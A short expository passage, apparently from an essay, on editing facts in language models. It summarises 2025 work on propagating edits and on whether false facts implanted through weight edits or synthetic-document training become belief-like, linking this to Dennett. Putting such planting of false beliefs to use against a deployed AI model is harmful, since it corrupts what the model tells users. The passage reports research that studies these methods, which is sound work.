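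More recent methods update more of what follows from an edited fact. In 2025 Zeyu Leo Liu, Greg Durrett and Eunsol Choi trained a second network to adjust each edit for this purpose, which nearly doubled accuracy on questions whose answers the new fact did not state. The advantage was considerably smaller for people, places and relations absent from the second network's training, so what it learned was less general than one would hope.

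Also in 2025, Stewart Slocum, Julian Minder and colleagues asked how deeply models believe the facts that researchers implant. They tested whether a model used a false fact in estimates several logical steps away, whether it stood by the fact when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the fact from what the model had learned normally. Direct edits to the weights did poorly on these tests. Training on many artificial documents that treated the fact as true often produced something that behaved like an ordinary belief. This is close to what Dennett predicted, since the documents supply many of the surrounding beliefs that Tom lacked.

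Even this method worked badly for claims that contradicted basic world knowledge. Models dropped these claims more easily when questioned, and probes could distinguish them from real knowledge. If memory were a list of separate sentences, adding a false sentence would be as easy as adding a true one, however badly it fitted with the rest.
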